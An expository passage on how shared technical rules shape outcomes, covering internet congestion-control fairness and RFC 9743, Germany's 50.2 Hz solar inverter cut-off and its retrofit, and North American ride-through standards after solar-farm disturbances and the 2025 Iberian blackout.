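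Some harm is unavoidable whenever two people share a link, so the measure needs a limit, which Ware and colleagues take from existing practice. A new algorithm is acceptable beside CUBIC if it does CUBIC connections at most about as much harm as they already do one another. Suppose every connection on some future internet kept exactly ten packets in the queue. A rule that new algorithms must imitate existing ones would make a new one keep ten as well. The harm test would allow it to keep any number up to ten, so a new algorithm could improve on the existing ones.

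The harm test deals best with the objection that TCP-friendliness locks in TCP's faults. It allows gentler algorithms, and faster ones that use only the capacity existing senders leave idle. But the limit depends on how those existing senders behave. Where they already fill every queue, another sender that does the same adds little harm by this measure, and video calls on that link stay bad. The proposal leaves open how widely an algorithm must be used to deserve protection. If everybody moved to something more aggressive, the old algorithm would presumably lose its protection, which is a slower version of the spiral Floyd feared. The test also takes more work than a fairness index, because somebody has to measure how each connection performs alone.

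### RFC 9743

In March 2025 the IETF adopted much of this thinking in RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, which replaced its 2007 guidance. Its editors, Duke and Fairhurst, say they do not know whether the earlier document's writers expected developers to wait for permission, but the developers of CUBIC and BBR had not waited. The new document therefore governs what the IETF will publish and endorse, and its editors hope developers will find a public specification useful enough to want one.

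The first group of tests concerns an algorithm sharing a link only with copies of itself. The algorithm must avoid congestion collapse, either by stopping when losses pass some threshold or by using full backoff, in which the sender slows to one packet per round trip and, if the congestion persists, waits exponentially longer between single packets. It should also avoid long queues and high packet loss. Duke and Fairhurst name BBRv1 as an algorithm that failed to avoid high loss. Long queues are a newer concern that Floyd's principles do not cover, and both Reno and CUBIC still cause them.

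Developers must also test the algorithm against the IETF's standard ones and assess whether it does more harm to other traffic than they do, in delay and packet loss as well as throughput. They must check that it cannot starve other connections and that it backs off if it stops receiving acknowledgements. They must also examine how short and long transfers affect each other. The tests must include a link with a simple first-come, first-served queue. Other cases, with varying degrees of obligation, include wireless links, satellite paths, sudden changes of route and senders that break the rules.

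The document does not require strict friendliness to Reno or CUBIC. A proposal that significantly harms standard traffic is suspect, and the community then weighs it. Almost none of the criteria have a pass mark. According to *CCWG Working Group*, the IETF's minutes of a March 2024 meeting held during the drafting, the engineer Christian Huitema stressed that fairness has several dimensions and that earlier assessments had compared bandwidth in simulations. A single threshold would be hard to defend across all those dimensions, but without one a developer cannot know in advance what will pass, and two groups of reviewers could disagree about the same figures.

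Each specification must state in its opening summary whether the IETF considers the algorithm safe for the internet, and in which environments it should not be used. An algorithm for general use can gain only experimental status if it lacks evidence from internet-scale deployment. Experimental algorithms should not be enabled by default, and should run only where somebody is measuring them and can switch them off. An algorithm with solid data from large deployments can be proposed directly for the standards track. These rules more or less allow the route that CUBIC took, since the best evidence for approval now comes from having deployed first.

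The neighbour tests have a practical gap. Duke and Fairhurst regret that many widely used algorithms for calls and other live media have no complete public specification, so a developer can run experiments against them but cannot analyse them.

### Who gets how much

Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, tested whole services, whereas most studies test one algorithm against another in a laboratory. Their system opens two live services at once, such as a YouTube video and a Dropbox download, through a link it controls, and records how much bandwidth each receives. The figures date mostly from mid-2023. They cover links of 8 and 50 megabits per second, with a 50-millisecond round trip and a deep queue. Each service's fair share is half the link, unless one needs less, in which case the other may have the rest.

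On average, the losing service got 72% of its fair share. A OneDrive download did worst, getting 16% on the faster link when competing with the file-sharing service Mega. Even when two copies of the same service competed, the loser averaged only 88%. The results for a plain test download over a single CUBIC connection show that the rival's algorithm explains little of the outcome.

| Rival service | Rival's algorithm | Connections | CUBIC's share on 8 Mbit/s | CUBIC's share on 50 Mbit/s |
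|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | BBRv1 | 1 | 127% | 99% |
| Google Drive | BBRv3 | 1 | 83% | 85% |
| Netflix | NewReno | 4 | 20% | 99% |
| Mega | BBR | up to 5 | 34% | 27% |

*Percentages of the fair share, from Philip and colleagues. Above 100%, the test download got more than its fair share.*

YouTube and Mega both used forms of BBR but sit at opposite ends of the table. Netflix used a descendant of Reno, the algorithm that defined friendliness, yet on the slow link it left the test download a fifth of its fair share because it opened four connections. Briscoe's objection applies here. The number of connections doesn't fully explain the results either. When the researchers replaced Mega with five ordinary BBR connections, the CUBIC and NewReno downloads got 80–90% of their fair shares, while Dropbox fell from almost 90% to 33%. They suspect the difference arises because Mega fetches files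 in batches of five pieces, which produces bursts of traffic.

On congested links, services that fill the queue also delayed between 40% and 90% of the packets in a video call beyond the recommended limit. The team found no way to identify the bad pairings except by testing every service against every other, which took about two weeks for twelve services. The operators they spoke to were mostly surprised by the results.

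Ware and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of BBRv3 in August 2026. They refined the harm measure into relative harm, which subtracts the loss that equal sharing would cause anyway. If one connection joins three others, each of the three should lose a quarter of its throughput, so a loss of exactly a quarter counts as zero relative harm. On the slow, short paths where BBRv1 harmed CUBIC most, BBRv3 did 81% less harm. In one test of a single BBR connection against five CUBIC connections on a 25-megabit link with a small queue, relative harm fell from 0.68 to 0.09.

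On fast, long paths, BBRv1 and BBRv3 did similar harm. In one test, a CUBIC connection and two BBRv3 connections shared a 200-megabit link with a 160-millisecond round trip. An equal share was 67 megabits per second, but CUBIC averaged 23 over the whole three minutes and only 4 after the connections had settled. Many published studies use tests of a minute or less, so some reassuring results may come from tests that ended too soon. Short tests can also overstate unfairness. In a different test, CUBIC dominated BBRv1 at first, but the shares became nearly equal after 100 seconds. Short BBR transfers also remain a problem. After four ten-second transfers on a 175-megabit link, a long CUBIC connection took about as long to recover from BBRv3 as from BBRv1.

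Because no one can test every combination of speed, delay, queue and number of connections, the team also built a program called HarmGen that searches for the most harmful ones. It starts with 60 random settings, tests them, keeps the most harmful half, mixes and alters those, and repeats. On a pair of older algorithms whose bad cases are rare, 300 HarmGen tests found much more harmful cases than 300 random tests did, though the harm was typically still 28% below that of the worst cases in a sweep of 3,500. A developer could use such a search to answer RFC 9743's question about where an algorithm is unsafe.

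### BBR at the IETF in 2026

The IETF's working group on congestion control adopted BBR as an official work item in October 2024, eight years after Google released it. Two editors from Google and one from Meta are writing the specification of BBRv3, and they aim only for experimental status. Swett, one of the Google editors, proposed criteria for publication in a March 2026 talk in Shenzhen, *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (Swett, 2026). The criteria include several large deployments, a text that programmers can follow for both TCP and QUIC (a newer transport protocol), fair sharing among BBR connections, and coexistence with Reno and CUBIC. Swett argued that publishing a good draft within a reasonable time was better than improving BBR indefinitely.

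"Coexistence" has no numerical threshold, so people could cite the results on fast, long paths for either side of an argument. The experimental label is also odd, because RFC 9743 says experimental algorithms should not be defaults and BBR already runs across Google's sites, though Google can measure it there and switch it off. The sixth revision of the draft is dated 6 July 2026. At that time, the IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* still listed it as a working-group document, a stage before submission for publication.

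### Capacity and traffic shaping

All these rules assume that the senders' algorithms decide who gets bandwidth. Capacity and traffic shaping (the speed limits that network operators set) arguably matter more now.

Many transfers are so short that they finish before they meet any congestion. Others need only a limited rate. Netflix needed at most 8 megabits per second in the Prudentia tests, YouTube 13 and a Google Meet call 1.5, so several of them can share a 50-megabit line without competing. That is why Netflix's effect on the test download disappeared between the two columns of the table, although its algorithm and its four connections had not changed. Operators can also prevent competition by shaping traffic. If they limit each household to less than the shared network can carry, one household's downloads cannot slow another's, and only devices in the same home compete. Operators can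 also separate traffic into different queues. Ware and colleagues tested Prague, a low-delay algorithm that relies on such a separation, and found a worst relative harm of 0.26, against 0.81 for BBR.

On this view, extra capacity helps users more than another decade of argument about friendliness would. I find that persuasive for video but much less so for file transfers, which have no maximum rate and fill any link. Mega did as much damage at 50 megabits per second as at 8, and BBRv3 starved a CUBIC connection at 200.

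According to Philip and colleagues, most internet providers do little to police congestion between users and forward packets in the order they arrive. APNIC's *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022) explains that there are too many connections for a central body to allocate bandwidth among them, so the senders have to do it.

Shaping cannot entirely replace backoff either. Floyd pointed out that routers that give every connection an equal turn can guarantee fairness on a link but cannot be relied on to prevent congestion collapse, because they may still forward packets that a slower link later drops. Spare capacity is also unevenly spread. Philip and colleagues set their slow link at 8 megabits per second because that speed marked the bottom tenth of countries by median broadband speed. The typical losing service got 69% of its fair share on that link, compared with 86% on the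 faster one.

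## Germany's solar inverters and the 50.2 Hz cut-off

A shared rule put Germany's electricity grid at risk, whereas the internet collapsed in 1986 because its senders had no rule for backing off. The German rule required every small generator to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By 2011, so many solar systems followed it that a moderate disturbance on a sunny day could have led to blackouts across Europe.

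### Frequency and the 3-gigawatt reserve

Europe's alternating current runs at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and the generators in large power stations spin in step with it. When they produce more power than customers use, the surplus speeds them up and the frequency rises. When there is too little power, they lose some of their rotational energy and the frequency falls. Because generators from Portugal to Turkey turn together, the frequency is practically the same everywhere. A controller at any socket can therefore detect whether the whole continent has too much power or too little, without communicating with any other device.

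Power stations that provide reserve automatically adjust their output in proportion to the frequency error. They use about half of the reserve when the frequency is 0.1 Hz away from 50 Hz, and all of it at 0.2 Hz. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, explains that the reserve is 3 gigawatts (GW) because the largest single failure the grid must survive is the loss of two nuclear units connected at the same point. If the frequency still falls to 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

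### Why small generators had the same cut-off

Requirements from 2005 and 2006 made generators on Germany's low-voltage networks, the local wires that serve homes and small firms, switch off immediately at 50.2 Hz, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. The limits were tight mainly for safety. Engineers had designed local networks only to deliver power. If a fault cuts a street off from the grid, its rooftop solar panels may keep the wires live and endanger repair crews. Supply and demand in that street are unlikely to match, so the frequency soon drifts, and generators with tight frequency limits shut down.

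The threshold also suited the grid as a whole. At 50.2 Hz the reserve is fully used and there is still too much power, so switching off some generators helps. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the testing and certification company DNV, calls the rule appropriate in itself.

Solar power was negligible when the rule came in, so it hardly mattered that every device had the same cut-off. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it on low-voltage networks. The economics ministry's (BMWi) *Grid-related ancillary services* estimates that about 9 GW would switch off at 50.2 Hz, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations produce, while Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. An earlier edition of the European study, ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2013), puts the wind and solar capacity with this cut-off at 19.2 GW across continental Europe. The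 lowest of these figures is three times the reserve.

As in West Murray, tests of single devices could not have revealed the problem. DNV argues that running real devices against a simulated grid would have revealed it beforehand. Keeping a running total of the capacity set to disconnect at each frequency would also have revealed it, much more cheaply. ENTSO-E later proposed tracking these settings, possibly in a common database.

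### What a rise to 50.2 Hz could have set off

According to Döring, the frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during the European grid failure of 2006. A combination of smaller events could also raise it to that level. Many power stations start and stop at the same time in the morning and evening, which can push the frequency well away from 50 Hz. It was also around 50.1 Hz at midday on 4 May 2012, during normal operation. If the cable that exports power from France to Britain failed at such a moment, the continent would suddenly have 2 GW too much power, which at typical demand would raise the frequency by roughly another 0.1 Hz.

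ENTSO-E simulated this failure for a sunny day with very low demand. It assumed that Germany and Italy had already converted most of their older systems, which left 6.3 GW of output that would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz.

1. The cable fails, and the frequency rises from 50.1 Hz to above 50.2 Hz.
2. The 6.3 GW disconnects, so the surplus turns into a shortage and the frequency falls.
3. Between 49.8 and 49.6 Hz, another 0.7 GW disconnects because those generators have lower limits as well.
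4. At 49.5 Hz, more than 5 GW follows.
5. The frequency reaches 49 Hz, and the grid starts cutting off customers.

Without the conversions, the frequency would have dropped so fast that the first round of cutting off customers could not have prevented a collapse.

If the frequency recovered and all the inverters reconnected at once, the cycle could start again, a problem DNV says is often called the yo-yo effect. ENTSO-E recommended that a generator reconnect only after the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for one to five minutes, and then raise its output by no more than 20% of its maximum per minute.

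The evidence for the cascade comes from simulations, and ENTSO-E describes its assumptions as "realistic but pessimistic". Demand as low as in its scenario normally occurs at night, when solar panels produce nothing. But a loss of 9 GW would exceed the 3 GW reserve whatever the simulations assume.

### A gradual reduction

Germany changed the rule for new systems first. Manufacturers could adopt new settings voluntarily from April 2011, and from January 2012 the standard VDE-AR-N 4105, by the German electrical engineering association VDE, made them compulsory. An inverter must now stay connected above 50.2 Hz and reduce its output gradually until 51.5 Hz. An inverter manual, ManualsLib's *Active/Reactive Power Control and LVRT (Optional)*, quotes the slope as 40% per hertz of the power that the system was producing when the frequency passed 50.2 Hz:

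output = *P* × (1 − 0.4 × (frequency − 50.2))

A system producing 10 kilowatts when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz cuts back to 9.6 kilowatts at 50.3 Hz, 8.8 at 50.5 Hz and 4.8 at 51.5 Hz. The starting power *P* stays fixed. If the inverter recalculated it from its current output, each cut would lead to another, even if the frequency didn't change.

This performance-based requirement replaces a very high gain at one frequency with a low gain over a wide range. A group of inverters producing 10 GW now sheds 0.4 GW for each tenth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz, instead of losing all of its output at 50.2 Hz.

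Many older inverters could not reduce their output gradually as grid frequency rose, but technicians could change their cut-off frequency. The government later specified sixteen different cut-off values for these inverters, between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, so that only a sixteenth of the group would disconnect at each step.

| Frequency | Old cut-off | Sixteen staggered cut-offs | VDE-AR-N 4105 slope |
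|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50.3 Hz | 0 | 8.75 | 9.6 |
| 50.5 Hz | 0 | 6.25 | 8.8 |
| 51.0 Hz | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 51.5 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

*Remaining output in GW of a group that was producing 10 GW, with capacity spread evenly over the staggered values.*

The staggered cut-offs approximate a gradual reduction in output as frequency rises, but the combined drop is about three times as steep, and owners lose all their output by 51 Hz. The staggering was a compromise to avoid replacing working inverters.

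The delay of the response matters as well as its size, as with the pumps on the shared tank. In *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a 2018 report for the economics ministry, Döring, Beier and colleagues cite a finding by the German transmission operators that the slope also needs explicit requirements on timing. They could not say how the converted older systems, which have fixed cut-offs and no defined delay, would affect the grid when the frequency is too high.

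### Retrofitting the existing systems

Changing the standard did not fix the inverters already installed. The transmission operators, the solar industry association, VDE's network forum and the government therefore commissioned a study from Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. The study, summarised in the slides *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), recommended converting all low-voltage solar systems above 10 kilowatts that had started up since September 2005, about 315,000 systems with 9 GW of capacity. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems far larger than 100 kilowatts. At 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, the work would take about three years.

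The study put the cost of the conversion at €65–175 million, or roughly €200–560 per system, excluding the administrative costs of manufacturers and network operators. It considered the VDE slope, a similar curve from an older guideline for medium-voltage networks, and staggered cut-offs, which it expected to account for about two-thirds of the conversion. It left out small rooftop systems to limit the cost, which was reasonable because the grid can tolerate some simultaneous loss of output. ENTSO-E later put the safe limit for such a loss at 4.5 GW for all of continental Europe.

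The government made the retrofit compulsory through the System Stability Ordinance of July 2012 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes*, 2012). An inverter had to meet VDE-AR-N 4105 if it could without being replaced. Otherwise it got the medium-voltage curve or, if that was also impossible, a staggered cut-off. Owners were exempt if every option would have required a new inverter. The transmission operators assigned the staggered cut-offs to spread them evenly over the capacity in each control zone. Inverters with staggered cut-offs also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

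The local network operators had to organise and pay for the work. They could recover half the cost through network charges and the other half through the renewable energy levy, so electricity customers bore the cost. Owners paid only if they insisted on choosing their own technician, and then only the extra cost. That seems fair, since they had installed what the rules demanded. Owners still had to supply details of their inverters and let the technicians in. Döring writes that an owner who refused could lose the feed-in tariff, the guaranteed price for solar power.

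Technicians also had to identify each inverter's model. The transmission operators' page *System Stability Regulation* describes a list that matched each model to one of the options. In March 2013 the operators added a table because some inverters by SMA and Schüco displayed an internal label where technicians expected the model name. By the end of September 2013, a month after the deadline for systems above 100 kilowatts, technicians had converted 14,330 systems containing 193,717 inverters.

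The next group, some 90,000 systems between 30 and 100 kilowatts, was due by May 2014 but ran late because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to coordinate. In August 2014, pv magazine reported that about half of all affected systems were done, with the last deadline four months away. ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish at the end of 2015, or possibly a year later.

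The final count was higher than the study's estimate. Döring and colleagues report that the programme covered about 500,000 solar systems with 14.5 GW, and that the 50.2 Hz work was complete by the end of 2018. The ordinance had a somewhat wider scope than the study, including some medium-voltage systems, which probably explains part of the increase. Döring and colleagues estimate that between 2.65 and 3.35 GW of output on low-voltage networks could still disconnect too early. The figure is a range because the settings of some systems were not reliably recorded. Germany's share of the European limit is 3.16 GW, so it is unclear whether the country met it.

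### The 49.5 Hz problem

Many wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants had a similar fault at low frequency. They disconnected at 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. BMWi gives their capacity as 27 GW in about 21,000 plants. The government extended the ordinance to them in 2015.

Under these stricter terms, the plants' operators had to arrange the work themselves, normally within twelve months, and could be fined if they did not. They also paid the first €7.50 per kilowatt of capacity and a quarter of any cost above that, so the operator of a 1,000-kilowatt plant with a bill of €11,500 paid €8,500. The new settings kept a plant connected from 47.5 to 50.2 Hz and staggered the upper cut-offs between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. Transmission operators had to check a sample of the plants. Emergency generators were exempt, and so were plants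 that would have needed a new generator or drive train even for less demanding settings.

By the end of 2018 the second programme was nearly finished, and Döring and colleagues estimated that at most 1.2 GW in Germany could still disconnect too early when the frequency fell, just under the limit of about 1.3 GW. But other countries' generators share the same frequency. In simulations based on a year of weather and demand, losing 3 GW of generation when the frequency was already at 49.9 Hz caused customers to be cut off in 341 hours of the year, mostly during the day on weekends and holidays. Converting another 3 GW of generators outside Germany with cut-offs between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz prevented this in all of those hours.

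Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofit programmes by then, although Portugal and Switzerland had plans. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out, which takes 10 to 20 years. Under a partial solution from ENTSO-E's members for the 50.2 Hz threshold, transmission operators in countries that had delayed their retrofits would contract an extra 750 megawatts of reserve for the sunny hours at their own expense, contributing something towards the risk they imposed on their neighbours.

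### Solar peaks and remote control

The slope in VDE-AR-N 4105 is a last defence. In Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, grid expert Bernd Engel explains how inverters throttle their output. The article adds that the method has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the frequency. The German regulator is more cautious. Bundesnetzagentur's *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025) calls it "very risky" for the grid to reach the point where most solar systems reduce output automatically.

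Germany had more than 100 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2024, and network operators could not control about half of it remotely. Systems below 25 kW generally did not have to be controllable, and many network operators had no means of controlling those between 25 and 100 kW. Owners of small systems also received a fixed payment, so they had no reason to stop generating when nobody needed the power. Around midday on Easter Sunday 2025, Germany generated over 8 GW more than it used. Its neighbours took the surplus, and wholesale prices fell as low as minus €50 per megawatt hour. Those countries will take less of Germany's surplus as they build more solar systems of their own.

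The Solar Peak Act, in force since February 2025, tries to prevent such surpluses before they raise the frequency. Owners of new small systems may feed in only 60% of their rated capacity unless they sell the power on the market, usually through a service provider. They receive no support in hours with negative prices. Owners who fail to install required remote control face penalties, and network operators must report on their progress every year. Whether a system must be controllable depends partly on its size, its start date and whether the network operator has successfully tested the control equipment, according to a 2025 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

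The act mainly affects new systems. According to *Spotlight Erneuerbare Stromerzeugung* (2026), a June report from the energy industry association BDEW, additions reached record levels between 2023 and 2025, and owners had already registered a further 6.7 GW in 2026.

Prices and remote commands could also trigger many systems at once. If thousands of systems stop feeding in power when the price drops below zero, they will all stop together, much as the old inverters did at 50.2 Hz. Network operators know most prices in advance, though, and can prepare. Remote commands come without notice, and a fault or an attack could send the same one to many systems at once. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has warned that the act could expose the power supply to Chinese interference, because China makes many of the inverters.

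## Rules that keep inverters connected through disturbances

Germany's old rule required small generators to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. North America's rules for large plants were meant to keep them connected, yet solar farms there cut their output by hundreds of megawatts when a short circuit disturbed the grid for a few hundredths of a second. Often a rule permitted this, and sometimes one seemed to require it.

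Ride-through means staying connected and behaving as specified during a short disturbance of voltage or frequency. A short circuit on a high-voltage line pulls the voltage down over a wide area until automatic switches isolate the line, normally within about a twentieth of a second. If the power plants in that area switch off during the dip, the grid loses their output as well as the line.

### How to read a ride-through curve

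A ride-through curve sets how long a plant must stay connected at each level of voltage or frequency. The table gives the voltage curve that PRC-029-1, *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (2024), requires of solar farms and batteries. The standard comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve them.

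| Voltage (% of normal) | Minimum time connected | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120 | None | May disconnect |
| 110–120 | 1 second | Support the voltage with current |
| 105–110 | 30 minutes | Keep delivering power |
| 90–105 | No limit | Keep delivering power |
| 70–90 | 6 seconds | Support the voltage with current |
| 50–70 | 3 seconds | Support the voltage with current |
| 25–50 | 1.2 seconds | Support the voltage with current |
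| 10–25 | 0.32 seconds | Support the voltage with current |
| Below 10 | 0.32 seconds | May pause its current |

If a fault pulls the voltage down to 40%, the plant must stay connected for at least 1.2 seconds before it may disconnect. Dip durations add up over any ten-second period, so two dips to 60% lasting two seconds each exceed the three-second allowance for that voltage. Wind farms follow similar rules, but some of the required times are shorter.

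The frequency curve has fewer steps. North American grids run at 60 Hz, and a plant must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. Outside that range, but still between 57.0 and 61.8 Hz, it must stay connected for 299 seconds in any ten minutes. It may disconnect beyond those limits.

### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in the Cajon Pass in southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. The one at 11:45 caused the largest loss of solar power, which NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) puts at 1,178 megawatts (MW). Switches isolated the fault in about 42 milliseconds, and it did not disconnect any solar farms. The farms stopped supplying power because of how their inverters reacted to the distorted voltage.

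About 700 MW disconnected because the inverters misread the frequency. An inverter calculates frequency from how far the voltage wave has moved since the last reading. A short circuit can shift the wave abruptly, and over a very brief measurement the shift looks like a change in frequency. A 57 Hz wave falls about 11 degrees behind a 60 Hz wave in 10 milliseconds, so a sudden backward shift of 11 degrees, measured over 10 milliseconds, also reads as 57 Hz. Averaged over 100 milliseconds, the same shift would read as 59.7 Hz, which is harmless. These inverters tripped within 10 milliseconds of a reading of 57 Hz or less, then waited about five minutes before restarting. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The manufacturers confirmed the explanation by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model's reading was very close to the 57 Hz setting.

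Another 450 MW or so was lost when inverters stayed connected but stopped sending current because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. Engineers call this momentary cessation. The voltage recovered almost at once, but the inverters took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. About 100 MW more tripped for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

The grid kept running, and most of the lost output returned within five minutes. But operators searched for similar events and had found eleven by May 2017, the smallest a loss of 30 MW. NERC's task force also simulated a fault in a future California grid with more solar power, and found that voltage could fall below 90% of normal at 7,200 MW of inverters at once. It concluded that inverters should restore their output within five seconds.

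### What the rules permitted

The standard then in force, PRC-024-2, had a curve much like the later one, with a "no-trip" area in the middle. For frequencies of 57 Hz and below in the western grid, its table listed "instantaneous trip". NERC meant that a plant could disconnect at those frequencies to protect its equipment if necessary. Manufacturers took this as an instruction and set their inverters to disconnect immediately.

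Inside the no-trip area, the standard required plants to stay connected. A solar farm in momentary cessation is still connected, since no switch has opened, but it supplies no current to the grid. Some manufacturers called this riding through. Contracts between solar farms and the Californian grid operator reinforced that reading, because they required a plant to remain online but allowed it to "cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault".

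The US electrical code required solar developers to buy inverters certified to UL 1741, a safety test that drew heavily on IEEE 1547, a 2003 standard for generators below 10 MW on local networks. Like the German cut-off, IEEE 1547 was mainly meant to protect repair crews, so it favoured disconnecting quickly. Manufacturers used the same settings as defaults on large solar farms. A developer could therefore need a certificate for behaviour that conflicted with the NERC standard.

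NERC described this conflict in 2017, and it was still causing losses five years later. On 9 May 2021, solar plants up to 200 miles from an ordinary fault near Odessa, Texas, lost more than 1,100 MW of output (NERC, 2021). In a second Odessa disturbance in 2022, inverters from a single manufacturer lost about 1,115 MW from three different causes, according to the *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. One cause was a protection that disconnected the inverter when the voltage wave shifted by more than 15 degrees. Neither the high-voltage grid nor the inverter needed that protection, but UL 1741 certification required it. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or turning the protection off. Each plant's owner then had to request the change.

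Problems also went unnoticed when a plant differed from its documentation. Planners study a new plant using a computer model, which is only useful if it matches the installed settings. In his *August 2026 NERC Update* (2026), Mark Henry of Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, lists a draft commissioning guideline meant to check that match and a new standard, approved by FERC in February 2026, on verifying generator models.

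### From voluntary standards to PRC-029

The engineers' own standards changed first. A 2014 amendment to IEEE 1547 allowed the small generators it covered to ride through disturbances. The full revision, IEEE 1547-2018, required them to do so within defined limits of voltage, frequency and time. IEEE 2800-2022 did the same for inverter-based plants on the high-voltage grid, but it was binding only if a grid operator or regulator adopted it.

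In October 2023, FERC's Order 901 directed NERC to write mandatory standards on data sharing, model validation, grid studies and the performance of inverter-based plants. FERC noted that the industry had known about inverters disconnecting during disturbances since at least 2016. It declined to require NERC to use IEEE 2800 because it had seen no evidence that IEEE 2800 was better than NERC's own standards.

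FERC's 2025 order *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* recounts that a third industry ballot on the ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, failed in 2024. NERC then called a technical conference under a procedure that lets its board take special action when voters fail to pass a standard FERC has demanded. After hearing industry comments there, NERC dropped the idea of limits stricter than those in IEEE 2800. The board adopted the standard that October, and FERC's order approved it in July 2025.

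PRC-029-1 addresses the failures in California and Texas almost one by one. It calls the area inside the curve the "must ride-through zone" and everything outside it the "may ride-through zone", so manufacturers can no longer mistake the edge of the curve for an order to disconnect. Plants must base their frequency settings on measurements over a period, typically three to six cycles (50 to 100 milliseconds), rather than on a single instantaneous reading. Momentary cessation is allowed only when the voltage falls below 10%, and the plant must resume supplying current within five cycles of the voltage returning to a higher zone. In most cases it must be back at full output within one second, a fifth of the time NERC's task force suggested in 2017. A plant may disconnect because of a shift in the voltage wave only if the shift exceeds 25 degrees and something other than a fault caused it, which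 rules out the 15-degree setting used at Odessa.

This requirement is more strictly performance-based than the older standard, which covered the settings of protective equipment. Owners must show that the plant's design can meet the curve and keep recordings from real disturbances to show that the plant met it. Under the standard, a design that falls short is a lower-severity violation, and an actual failure to ride through is a severe one. Spinning generators remain under a settings standard because NERC judged that they did not need performance rules.

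Old equipment is the main weakness of these rules. One manufacturer told NERC's task force that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep sending current when voltage falls below 90% of normal, and some other makers had gone out of business. PRC-029-1 therefore exempts plants already in service if the owner documents a hardware limit that new software or settings cannot fix. The exemption lasts until somebody replaces the hardware, which could take decades. FERC accepted this but told NERC to assess later how much the exemptions harm reliability, and to consider whether projects still under construction and certain plants connected by direct-current lines should also be exempt.

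NERC's revision, PRC-029-2, won 88.12% support in a July 2026 ballot, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). NYSRC, New York's reliability council, voted against the revision, which passed its final ballot on 7 August. The original standard's first compliance date, 1 October 2026, was approaching, and manufacturers and their suppliers didn't have enough qualified people to do the work. Enforcement staff may therefore use discretion over the design parts of the standard, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. Smaller plants have until 1 January 2027.

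### The Iberian blackout

Staying connected helps only if something brings the voltage back inside the ride-through curve. That did not happen on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire supply. The trade site Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The first plants disconnected at 12:32, the collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring the supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

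A panel of 49 experts, chaired by two from grid operators unaffected by the blackout, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's conclusion that many factors interacted, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how voltage was regulated, and rapid cuts in output followed by disconnections in Spain. The voltage rose quickly, and generators disconnected in a cascade.

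Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy, and a plant that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. When the voltage goes too high, plants switch off to protect their equipment. Those that were absorbing reactive power stop doing so, and the voltage climbs further until it reaches the limits of other plants. This happened in Spain, where each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Germany's cut-off would at least have counteracted the high frequency that triggered it, because switching off generators lowers the frequency.

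Spanish rules at the time required large conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power to help hold the voltage steady. Most wind and solar farms only had to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A solar farm that cut its output quickly, for instance because prices had fallen, therefore also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage even though the farm was following the rule.

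Where voltage was measured also mattered. Manufacturers' data showed that many small solar inverters tripped on high voltage that day, and World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that small systems can trip even when the transmission grid's voltage is within limits. PRC-029-1 avoids this ambiguity for large plants by using the voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer. It wouldn't have solved Spain's problem, though, because it requires plants to stay connected for only one second above 110% of normal voltage, and not at all above 120%.

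Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the blackout revived doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable power, though the government and some experts reject those doubts. The panel's list of causes gives little support to blaming a single culprit. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had a seat on the panel and denies any wrongdoing.

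### Data centres that leave together

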